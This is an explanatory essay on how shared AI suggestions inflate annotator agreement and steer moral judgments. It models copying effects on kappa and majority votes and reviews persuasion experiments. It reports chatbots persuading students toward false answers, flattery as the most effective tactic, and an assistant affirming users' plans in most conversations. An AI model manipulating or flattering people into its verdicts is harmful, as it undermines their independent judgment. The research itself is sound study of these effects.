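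Agreement on moral material is often modest. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, report agreement for three datasets in which people marked the moral themes a text expresses, such as care or loyalty. On a version of kappa that treats the labels as equally common, trained annotators scored between 0.52 and 0.83, depending on the theme and dataset, and crowd workers between 0.33 and 0.44. Deciding who was in the wrong is probably harder than spotting a theme.

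### What agreement shows when raters work alone

According to Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, the fundamental assumption behind these measures is that data are reliable if annotators can be shown to agree. That inference holds only if the annotators worked independently. Two people who label the tipping post in separate rooms have only the post, the instructions and their general background in common. If they agree, another pair with the same instructions would probably agree too. Labels that are reliable in this sense may still be wrong, since the two people may share a prejudice.

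Agreement between independent raters is also some evidence that a label is correct, if a correct label exists. If there are two possible labels and two raters are each right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, both are right on 49% of posts (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree on 58%. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time (0.49 / 0.58).

When raters share assistance, they may agree because they read the same paragraph. The chance correction in kappa removes only the agreement raters would reach by assigning labels without regard to the post, so it does not remove agreement that comes from copying the same verdict on each post.

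### A model of copying

A simple model shows how much shared assistance can inflate agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that every post has a correct label, that "at fault" and "not at fault" are equally common, and that mistakes are equally likely in either direction. Each rater adopts the AI's verdict with probability a and otherwise judges alone with accuracy p. The AI has accuracy q. Raters' own mistakes are independent of each other and of the AI's. Let p = q = 0.7 and a = 0.6.

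An individual rater's accuracy is aq + (1 − a)p = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.70, the same as without assistance.

To find the agreement, take the posts the AI gets right and wrong separately. Where the AI is right, a rater is right by copying or by judging well alone, with probability a + (1 − a)p = 0.6 + 0.28 = 0.88. Where the AI is wrong, only judging alone can help, and the probability is (1 − a)p = 0.28. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

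- AI right: 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.789
- AI wrong: 0.28² + 0.72² = 0.597
- All posts: 0.7 × 0.789 + 0.3 × 0.597 = 0.731

Because raters use each label half the time, Pe is 0.5, and kappa is (0.731 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.46. Without assistance, the raters agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 of posts, and kappa is 0.16. When p and q are both 0.7, κ = 0.16 + 0.84a², so kappa always rises with more copying. Some annotation teams want an alpha of at least 0.667, and these raters could reach about that level by copying 78% of the verdicts.

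Now suppose five raters label each post and the majority decides. If each is right with probability c, at least three of the five are right with probability

M(c) = 10c³(1 − c)² + 5c⁴(1 − c) + c⁵

Without assistance, the majority's accuracy is M(0.7) = 0.837. With assistance, it is M(0.88) = 0.9857 where the AI is right and M(0.28) = 0.1376 where it is wrong, so overall it is 0.7 × 0.9857 + 0.3 × 0.1376 = 0.731. (The match with the agreement figure is a coincidence.) The majority's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 73.1%, although no individual rater became less accurate. A majority vote works because other raters outvote one person's mistake, and they can't do that if most of them have copied the same mistake.

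When raters copy a shared assistant, unanimous verdicts become more common and less trustworthy. Five independent raters are unanimous on 17% of posts, and 1.4% of those verdicts are wrong. If the five raters copy the assistant, they are unanimous on 43% of posts, and 13.6% of those verdicts are wrong.

The results depend on how good the AI is. In the assisted rows below, a is still 0.6 and p is 0.7.

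| | Individual accuracy | Kappa | Accuracy of five-rater majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 70% | 0.16 | 83.7% |
| AI accuracy 50% | 58% | 0.39 | 56.2% |
| AI accuracy 70% | 70% | 0.46 | 73.1% |
| AI accuracy 80% | 76% | 0.50 | 81.6% |
| AI accuracy 90% | 82% | 0.54 | 90.1% |

An AI that tossed a coin for each post and showed every rater the result would more than double kappa while making the labels much less accurate. An AI that was right 80% of the time would make every rater more accurate but the majority label slightly less accurate. The majority label would improve only if the AI's accuracy were above about 82%.

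Real raters probably do better than this, because people are more likely to copy on posts where they are unsure, and their own judgment is least reliable there. With p = 0.7, if raters copy less than about 29% of the time, the majority of a large enough group will still be right when the AI is wrong. Above that rate, adding raters only brings the majority closer to the AI's verdicts.

The loss can also be expressed as an effective number of raters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes a formula for this from survey statistics:

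effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the copying model, ρ equals a² when p = q, so five raters who copy 60% of the time (a = 0.6) are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.36), or about two, independent raters. Adding more raters cannot raise the equivalent number above 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, point out that this figure describes lost statistical information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. They studied ten AI judges that picked the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, a test that counted every vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that counted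 each item once did not. Researchers studying assisted raters can make the same mistake by treating 2,000 labels on 400 posts as 2,000 independent pieces of evidence.

### An experiment on theme labelling

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of shared suggestions on 410 online annotators. In the main experiment, annotators read excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes each excerpt expressed. This task resembles moral labelling in that several answers could be reasonable and unassisted annotators often disagreed.

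Five annotators labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups also saw themes suggested by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The majority labels included 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked when annotators saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the form displayed the suggestions. The share that all five annotators endorsed rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%.

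The researchers then treated the majority labels as an answer key and scored GPT-4 against it. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were in the key with the share of the key's labels that the model found. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. A team with only the assisted labels would have concluded that GPT-4 was fairly good at the task. Assistance also changed how the conversations were labelled. The majority chose "Basing decisions on data" for 4 excerpts without assistance and for 19 with it.

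Annotators who saw suggestions were more confident and felt they understood the task better, but they did no better on comprehension checks, which people failed 11.6% of the time overall. This is only limited evidence that the suggestions didn't help, because the checks used excerpts on which nearly everyone in a pilot group had agreed. Such checks can identify inattentive annotators but would not detect a modest improvement on hard excerpts.

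Annotators seem to have followed whichever model's suggestions they saw. In a replication with Llama, a model from Meta, annotators who saw Llama's suggestions agreed with Llama as closely as the earlier group had agreed with GPT-4. The F1 score was 0.79 in both cases, although the two models scored only 0.62 against each other. The suggestions may still have helped people notice themes they had missed, but the replication makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

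Moral judgments follow shared advice too. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found this for the dilemma of sacrificing one life to save five. As the title indicates, the advice worked even without an argument. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that people's moral inclinations shifted towards the principles built into the assistant they talked to.

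### Repairs and their limits

The simplest fix is to have raters record a label before they see any assistance. Researchers can then compute kappa on the first labels, which are still independent, and use the second labels to study what the assistance changed. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon et al., 2026) used this design for public comments on a US food-aid regulation. One annotator labelled each of 40 comments with a summary of its main argument, then saw four AI models' labels and could revise. The annotator revised 21 labels, 12 towards something a model had said and 9 towards a new wording that no model had proposed in its first round. With only the final labels, researchers could not have told these groups apart. But these counts come from one annotator and do not show whether the revisions improved the labels.

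Even when raters label a case independently first, AI assistance can still influence their second label. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* found that about a third of participants reversed an answer they had already committed to. This is striking because, according to the same study, people normally give other people's advice only 20% to 30% of the weight in their judgments. Kappa on the second labels is as inflated as it would be without the first labels, and a project that trains a model on the second labels is still using homogenized data.

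Researchers could also give different raters different assistants. This helps only if the assistants make different mistakes, and current models often make the same ones. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, treating the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different developers. Hossain and colleagues also found shared errors in newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a test of choosing the better answer, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

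In the copying model, if each rater had a different assistant and the assistants' errors correlated at 0.56, kappa would fall from 0.46 to 0.33, still about twice the unassisted 0.16. Adding weaker models would reduce the inflation more, since Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and small open ones, but some raters would then get worse help. Different assistants may be more useful when they write considerations instead of verdicts. The four models in the public-comments study nearly always agreed on whether a comment supported the regulation, but when they were free to name its main argument, all four chose the same theme for only 1.4% of comments.

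A third approach is to group the posts by the AI's verdict and compute agreement within each group. If raters are only copying, they will all say "at fault" on most posts where the AI said so, but they will not agree about which posts are the exceptions. In the copying model, a rater's own judgment matches the AI's on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of posts, so an assisted rater matches it on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 83.2%. Chance agreement within either group is therefore 0.832² + 0.168² = 0.720. The raters actually agree on 0.731, so kappa is (0.731 − 0.720) / (1 − 0.720) = 0.04. The same calculation gives 0.14 for unassisted raters, so copying lowers kappa within the groups even though it raises kappa across all posts from 0.16 to 0.46.

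*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to catch raters who secretly use a chatbot. Its method scores a rater by their agreement with another rater on the same item, minus the two raters' agreement across two different items that the AI gave the same label. The researchers tested it on ratings of AI answers, replacing some raters with simulated ones that copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. The method ranked a real rater above a simulated one 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods.

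The method works best when researchers sort by the model the raters actually used. Researchers trying to catch cheats may not know which model that was, but in a study of assistance they know what every rater saw. The method can reliably detect raters who copy some items outright, but not those who form a view and then blend it with the AI's, as many assisted raters will. Raters can also agree within a group because the assistant's text was more persuasive on some posts than on others. If the AI were always right, even honest raters would show no agreement within the groups, because the AI's verdict would already account for everything they had correctly noticed. Researchers should therefore sort the unassisted raters' labels in the same way and compare the two results.

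### Legitimate disagreement

Researchers can also report how many raters gave each label instead of only the majority. This matters because some disagreement is not a mistake. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues use the term "valid disagreement" for differences that come from real ambiguity in a text and that would appear again if the study were repeated. They distinguish it from a failure to replicate, where the labels just change from one attempt to the next. If 60% of one group of raters find the tipping poster not at fault and 40% disagree, and a second unassisted group splits the same way, the split is a reliable finding even though kappa is low. (Whether the individual raters would repeat their own labels is a separate check.)

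Assistance is likely to damage this kind of finding most on contested posts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the spread of human and AI judgments on real-life dilemmas. The models matched people closely when people agreed with each other, and much less well as disagreement grew. Suppose that, without assistance, 60% of raters would label the tipping post "not at fault" and 40% "at fault", and that with assistance they copy the AI 60% of the time. If the AI says "not at fault", 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84% of raters will say the same, and the minority will shrink from 40% to 16%. If it says "at fault", 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 76% will agree with it. Either distribution would look like a clear majority view. Reporting the distribution therefore solves the problem only if an unassisted group labels the same posts.

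Researchers can also suppress disagreement without AI assistance. When Najera and colleagues made their four models choose from a list of 17 expert-written categories instead of naming themes freely, the share of comments with full consensus rose from 1.4% to 29.9%. They argue that the list hid the different readings without settling which was right, and recommend keeping each labeller's reading on record. This recommendation seems right if the labels are meant to show what people think. It is less practical if a platform has to decide whether to remove a post, though even then the decision-makers may want to know if, say, 40% of raters disagreed.

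### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Some statistical methods use agreement between raters to estimate who is right without an answer key. The classic one, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, starts with a guess at each item's correct label, such as the majority's choice. It then compares each rater's labels with those guesses to estimate how often that rater makes each kind of mistake. Next, it uses those estimates to revise the guesses, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the results barely change.

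The method assumes that, given the correct label, raters make their mistakes independently. If they do, a rater who often matches the others does so mainly because they are all often right. Skorski and Landowska used a version of this method on their moral-theme datasets, adding each AI model as one more annotator, and the models typically ranked in the top quarter. The human labels come from datasets published between 2020 and 2022, so the annotators can't have copied from the study's models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

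With assisted raters, the same procedure would greatly overestimate accuracy. In the copying model, everyone's accuracy is 70%, including the AI's, but raters agree with each other on 73.1% of posts and with the AI on 83.2%. An analyst who assumed that raters and the AI made mistakes independently would infer an accuracy of 84% for the raters (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.731) and about 99% for the AI, in effect treating the AI's verdicts as the truth.

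Tests on AI judges support this. On one of Kohli's datasets, the Dawid-Skene method was right 70.7% of the time and a plain majority vote 72.0%. Dawid-Skene did slightly better than the majority on another dataset, but it never recovered much of the accuracy lost to shared errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges in which a method that assumes independence assigns the wrong label a probability close to 1, even though it uses the correct accuracy for each judge. The paper's own method also models which judges tend to vote together, and it did better than the standard methods on three real tasks.

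But more modelling can't fully replace outside information. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that if errors can depend on each other in any way, agreement no longer determines how accurate anyone is, so researchers need some cases with trusted answers. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label as it collects more opinions that share a bias. They also give conditions under which further reviews can't distinguish a correct label from a wrong one that the bias favours. For the tipping post, a sixth rater who has read the same list of considerations as the others adds little, less than one who hasn't.

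Peer prediction motivates raters by paying or scoring them according to how well their labels match or predict other raters' labels, so that honest effort is rewarded if everyone else makes an effort too. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) illustrate a weakness of this approach with students who grade each other's essays. The students can coordinate on length or grammar, which they can see at a glance, and collect the reward without judging the argument. Gao and colleagues prove that when raters share a signal that takes so little effort to observe, no general scheme based only on their reports can guarantee that honest effort earns everyone the highest reward.

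Raters who see the same AI verdict can easily agree by copying it. In the copying model, a rater who always judges alone matches a randomly chosen colleague on 58% of posts, and one who copies every verdict matches on 83%. Paying for agreement would therefore encourage raters to copy. Gao and colleagues found it better to compare some of each rater's work with a trusted evaluation and pay a flat rate for the rest. This also took fewer trusted evaluations than combining them with peer prediction. For moral labels, researchers would still have to decide whose evaluation to trust.

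### When convergence is a real improvement

Assistance can also raise agreement by correcting raters' mistakes. Some raters of the tipping post will miss that it was a pickup order, or will judge the custom of tipping instead of the person. If a reminder corrects them, they will agree more with careful readers, and their labels will be better by almost any standard. Something similar happened in the public-comments study, where the annotator had written that a proposal would improve the health of "less-affluent people" and broadened the label after a model picked out a quotation showing that it was too narrow. Schroeder and colleagues also accept that convergence towards an AI is not always a problem.

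Kappa alone can't distinguish better understanding from copying the AI, but the two affect raters' agreement differently on items that received the same AI verdict. Suppose assistance raises raters' own accuracy from 70% to 80% and nobody copies.

| | Kappa, all posts | Kappa within each AI verdict | Accuracy of five-rater majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 0.16 | 0.14 | 83.7% |
| Copying 60% of verdicts | 0.46 | 0.04 | 73.1% |
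| Better understanding, no copying | 0.36 | 0.32 | 94.2% |

A researcher who looked only at the first column would prefer the copying, but copying does worse in the second column, which needs no correct labels. Real assistance will probably lead to both some copying and some better understanding, and a persuasive text can also raise the figures in the second column. The comparison is therefore better at detecting heavy copying than at proving that understanding has improved.

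Questions about the facts of the post would provide more direct evidence, because they have correct answers. If assistance removes misunderstandings, raters should get more of these questions right, and the rise in agreement should come mainly from raters who had misread something. The questions have to be hard enough that unassisted raters often get them wrong, unlike the checks in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. A control group that reads the same facts on a plain page would also help. If agreement rises as much in that group as in the assisted group, the AI's opinion was probably not responsible.

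Researchers could also check whether raters still converge when the assistant changes. Raters who understand the post better should reach similar labels whichever model helped them, and should not follow the assistant when researchers reverse the side it argues for. They might also agree more on later posts that they label without help, at least if they had been misreading the instructions. When two unassisted groups split the same way on a post and nearly everyone already has the facts right, assistance has little misunderstanding to remove. If assisted raters still agree almost unanimously on such a post, they are more likely to be following the AI than understanding the post better.

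## Testing whether labels follow the assistant's opinion

The most direct way to find out whether raters follow an assistant's opinion is to reverse that opinion and see whether their labels change. For the tipping post, researchers could have one model write two arguments, one that the missing tip was permissible and one that it was wrong, then randomly assign each rater one to read. Everyone reads the same post, so any difference between the groups' labels beyond chance comes from the side the assistant took.

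### The steering effect and the common shift

The test also needs a group that labels the post without assistance. Let F be the share of raters who choose "permissible" after reading arguments for that verdict, A the share who choose it after reading arguments against, and U the unassisted share. Then

steering effect = F − A

common shift = (F + A) / 2 − U

Suppose 55% of unassisted raters choose "permissible", 70% do so after arguments for it, and 40% after arguments against it. The steering effect is 30 percentage points. The midpoint of the two assisted figures equals the unassisted 55%, so the common shift is zero. If the assisted figures were 75% and 65% instead, the steering effect would be 10 points and the common shift would be 15. In that case the labels probably changed because of something common to both conditions, such as a fact that raters had missed or the extra time spent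 thinking.

A steering effect of 30 points means that many labels depend on which side the assistant takes (in the copying model, the steering effect equals the copying rate). Whether this improves accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right. In the invented case, each version moved the result by 15 points. If one verdict is correct, one version moved raters toward it and the other moved them away. An assistant that is right on a share q of such posts would therefore change accuracy by 15q − 15(1 − q), or 15(2q − 1) points, which is a gain of 6 points if q is 0.7 and no gain if q is 0.5. Without an answer key, nobody knows q, so the test measures how much the labels depend on the assistant but not whether the assistant improves them.

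The common shift can mislead when unassisted raters mostly agree. Suppose 90% of them choose "permissible", and 40% of assisted raters adopt whatever verdict they see while the rest judge as they would alone. Then F is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 94%, A is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, and the common shift is −16 points. Nobody has learned anything; the shift is negative because more raters could be moved away from "permissible" than toward it. Researchers should therefore report F, A and the unassisted share for each post.

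Both measures also need many raters. With 200 raters in each group, each labelling one post, the 95% margin of error in the first example is about 9 points for the steering effect and 8 for the common shift, so the measured common shift could be zero even when there is a modest real one.

The two cases should be about equally long and well written, and someone should check that the model argued for the side it was assigned. The labels should stay out of training data, because the researchers pushed them in an arbitrary direction. Raters should also learn afterwards what the researchers did, since the effects can last for weeks.

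### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ran an early version of this test. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. They then showed each participant a trolley dilemma with one of these answers, telling some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

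In the footbridge dilemma, 63% of participants approved of pushing the man after ChatGPT advised it, and 25% approved after ChatGPT advised against it, a steering effect of 38 points. The team's later paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, reports 72% and 17% when participants were told the same text came from a moral advisor, a steering effect of 55 points. The common shift is unknown because every participant received advice.

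Most participants did not notice the influence. When Krügel and colleagues asked them whether they would have judged the same way without the advice, 80% said yes. But the judgments they thought they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read, so asking raters whether the assistant swayed them can't replace testing whether their labels change when the assistant takes the opposite side. The size of the effect is less certain because the analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified both the advisor and the advice. People who skimmed the advice may have been less affected.

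*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed this up in two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced people much like an expert's, but not on every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that a steering effect measured on one kind of post applies to another.

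### Chatbots with opposing principles

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* used conversations instead of a single piece of advice. In Study 1, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a chatbot and judged it again. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas once more without a chatbot.

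The study scored people with a method that Conway and Gawronski published in 2013. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings about a greater good, so rules and consequences point in different directions. In the other half the harm isn't worth it, and both say to reject the act. Someone who rejects harm only when it isn't worth it seems to be weighing consequences:

consequence score = share rejected when not worth it − share rejected when worth it

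rule score = share rejected when worth it / (1 − consequence score)

A person who rejects 5 of 10 acts in the first half and 9 of 10 in the second has a consequence score of 0.4 and a rule score of 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83. The study reports averages on a standardised scale, so some are negative.

| Score | Chatbot | Before | After the discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
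| Rule | Consequence-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequence | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence | Consequence-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own principles and left the other score roughly unchanged. Right after the discussion, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the consequence score, which are large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

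Study 2, unlike Study 1, included a group without a chatbot. Among its 274 participants, the average consequence score was 0.62 with the consequence-based chatbot, −0.59 with the rule-based one and 0.01 without a chatbot. The steering effect was therefore 1.21 and the common shift almost zero, much like the invented case. The average rule score was 0.45 with the rule-based chatbot, −0.28 with the consequence-based one and −0.18 without a chatbot, so the steering effect was 0.73 and the common shift about 0.27. This shift arose because the rule-based chatbot raised the rule score by 0.63 while the consequence-based one lowered it by only 0.10. It doesn't show that talking to any chatbot made people more attached to rules.

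### Persuasion without improvement

The study presents the two-week follow-up as evidence that participants had internalised the arguments and were not just being agreeable. That may be right, although they were judging the same 20 dilemmas and some may have remembered their earlier answers. But a change can last without being an improvement. The two chatbots moved people towards conflicting verdicts on half of the dilemmas, and both groups largely kept their new views. If lasting two weeks showed that a judgment had improved, conflicting verdicts on the same act would both count as improvements.

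In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot could lead one group of 53 people to judge some acts more strictly and others more leniently. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale and then discussed some of them with the chatbot. Where it argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that participants had not discussed in moral terms stayed at about 5.4.

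However, the chatbot's side depended on the first rating. It argued for leniency if that rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When people rate something again, extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle. The comparison acts started near the middle, so they would have shown little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but assigning the direction at random would have been more convincing.

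In the first section's invented example, 22 of 25 raters who switched to "at fault" kept that verdict a week later. This would be much weaker evidence of considered judgment if a second group had read the opposite case, switched the other way and kept its new verdict just as often. A follow-up should therefore include people from both groups and give everyone the same full information. If their verdicts converge, the researchers have found a judgment that is more stable than the assistant's influence.

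When questions have known answers, researchers can directly test whether an assistant that persuades people also improves their answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and then discuss five of them with a chatbot that argued for whichever answer the researchers had chosen. In an experiment where students never learned the correct answers, the chatbot persuaded over 90% of them on the fifth question if it had been right on the previous four, and over 89% if it had been wrong on all four.

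The fifth question was the one each student felt least sure about, among either those they had answered correctly or those they had got wrong. On such questions, the chatbot was just as persuasive when arguing for a false answer as for a true one. Students did better when they started with some confidence. Across two experiments, on the first question they discussed, which they had answered confidently, a chatbot that disagreed with them persuaded them 84% of the time when its answer was true and 57% when it was false. This suggests that people can tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent when they already know something about the subject. Raters of contested posts are often unsure, and nobody tells them whether the assistant was right.

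Persuasive conversations also contain more than reasons. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

### Conformity and counterarguments

Two other experiments on moral dilemmas report that AI strongly influenced people's judgments, but neither randomized which side the AI took. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, divided 165 people into four groups. One group judged 18 dilemmas alone. The other three first heard answers from a unanimous group of people, from an AI, or from an AI that added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against common moral opinion. People conformed more to the AI that gave reasons than to the AI that didn't (by 0.80 standard deviations), and about as much as to the unanimous group.

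The AI was a set of recordings that an assistant played on cue, which kept the answers uniform but left out real conversation. The groups were small, and the AI gave everyone the same answers, so the experiment can't be used to estimate a steering effect. The measure of conformity is also hard to interpret. The paper describes it as the distance from the control group's answers and counts a smaller distance as more conformity, although the AI was supposed to contradict those answers. Until this is cleared up, the main result deserves little weight.

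In the same experiment, participants answered aloud and also filled in a private form. In the group facing a human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6% and 0.8% in the two AI groups. People apparently felt pressure to agree with other people in public, but little need to hide disagreement from a machine. If raters follow an AI, making their labels private probably won't stop them.

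The other experiment is *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, in which about a third of 130 participants reversed their judgment on each trolley dilemma. The AI always opposed the participant's first answer, so there was no group in which it agreed or stayed silent. The experiment also had no human-written counterarguments for comparison. An experimenter reminded participants of their answer, had them read the counterargument aloud and asked them to judge again. Some might have changed their answer just because someone asked them to reconsider. The answer scale had six points and no neutral option, so a person near the middle could reverse by moving one point.

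In the study, people who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it, but people who trusted AI more were no more likely to do so. On the footbridge dilemma, older participants who reversed their judgment scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who did not. This fits the idea that some people deferred because they found the argument hard to answer. However, the researchers had not preregistered their analyses, and the older group had much less experience with chatbots than the younger one.

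### Advice that did not change decisions

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found no such influence when real money was involved (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*). Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Participants still found the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors.

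The researchers had not told the AI to take a side, and it mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations and hardly ever challenged it, so the result doesn't show that people resist AI advice once their choices have consequences. When the AI suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. When the same model was asked directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. An assistant's answer when asked directly can therefore be a poor predictor of what it tells raters, so researchers need to keep the conversations. The result is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by about £10 or raising them by £1.

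Assistants that do try to persuade people can change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was better than professional canvassers at raising real donations. In two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), people gave slightly more of a ten-cent bonus to charity after AI-written appeals than after human-written ones. Maier and colleagues therefore most likely got their result because the AI wasn't trying to change anyone's decision.

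Donating money also differs from giving a moral label, which costs the rater nothing. In the petition research, the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a study of donations can't show whether labels follow the assistant's opinion.

A study with financial incentives can include the full test. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) describes an experiment that paid people according to the die roll they reported, which gave them a reason to lie. Participants read advice to be honest, advice to be dishonest, or no advice. According to Maier and colleagues, research of this kind found that advice promoting dishonesty increased dishonesty whether a person or an AI had written it. A similar design for moral labels would show whether advice still steers raters when they have something at stake.

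### Good arguments should change minds

A large steering effect can reflect good judgment, because people are supposed to change their minds when they hear a good argument. Raters who hear only half of the case might reasonably switch in either direction. One who had not thought about the restaurant's staff might switch to "wrong" after reading about their wages, and another might switch the other way after reading that pickup customers use no table service. The target should not be zero, because a rater who ignored the assistant completely would show no steering effect but would also learn nothing from it.

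The objection is sound, so researchers shouldn't treat the steering effect as a measure of error. They need to distinguish raters who respond to the quality of the reasons from raters who just follow the assistant's verdict, and the basic test can't do this. In the invented figures below, both kinds of rater reach 70% after a strong case for "permissible". If both also fall to 40% after a strong case against it, both have a steering effect of 30 points.

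| What raters read before labelling | Raters who weigh reasons | Raters who defer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 55% |
| The verdict "permissible" without reasons | 57% | 68% |
| The verdict with weak reasons | 58% | 69% |
| The verdict with strong reasons | 70% | 70% |

The second row shows how far raters will follow a verdict without arguments. Researchers can test this by deleting the arguments and keeping the recommendation. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports an experiment of this kind with 1,269 people. With arguments, 70% approved of pushing the man after ChatGPT had advised it and 27% after it had advised against it, a steering effect of 43 points. Without arguments, the figures were 77% and 23%, a steering effect of 54 points. The difference between the two effects was not significant. Participants rated the advice as more plausible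 when it came with arguments, but they did not follow it more often. The researchers suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it.

This is fairly strong evidence of deference, but it comes from one famous dilemma, whose main arguments fit in a sentence and may occur to people anyway. Arguments can matter more elsewhere. When Jones and colleagues had a chatbot dispute correct answers that students had given with great confidence, 42% of the students abandoned the right answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line message stating the wrong answer. So reasons, or at least conversation, can greatly increase influence without improving accuracy. If raters follow the assistant more when it gives reasons, that doesn't show they assessed the reasons, because a longer explanation may just look more authoritative.

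Comparing strong and weak reasons for the same verdict is therefore more informative. For the tipping post, a strong argument for "permissible" might point out that the poster collected the food and received no table service, while a weak one might say that many people don't tip. The two texts should match in length, tone and confidence. To avoid relying on their own moral views, the researchers could ask a separate group, including people who reject the verdict, to rate how well each argument supports it. In the table, the difference between strong and weak reasons is 12 points for raters who weigh reasons and 1 point for those who defer. With 200 raters per group, the margin of error on the 12-point difference is about 9 points, so a study would need more raters or several posts to detect a much smaller difference.

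Past results suggest that the difference may well be small. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two attempts to replicate a 2012 experiment by Paxton, Ungar and Greene. Czech students read about consensual sex between adult siblings, with a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. Some had two minutes to think about the argument. In the first attempt, with 347 students, the strength of the argument made no difference. In the second, with 717, it had a very small effect, and extra time to think did not increase it. Few subjects provoke such firm reactions, so these results don't prove that people ignore reasons in general. A null result is also ambiguous, because raters may be deferring to the assistant, they may have already made up their minds, or the supposedly strong argument may not be much better than the weak one. Giving the weak argument a definite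 defect, such as a false statement about the post, leaves less room for dispute about which argument is worse.

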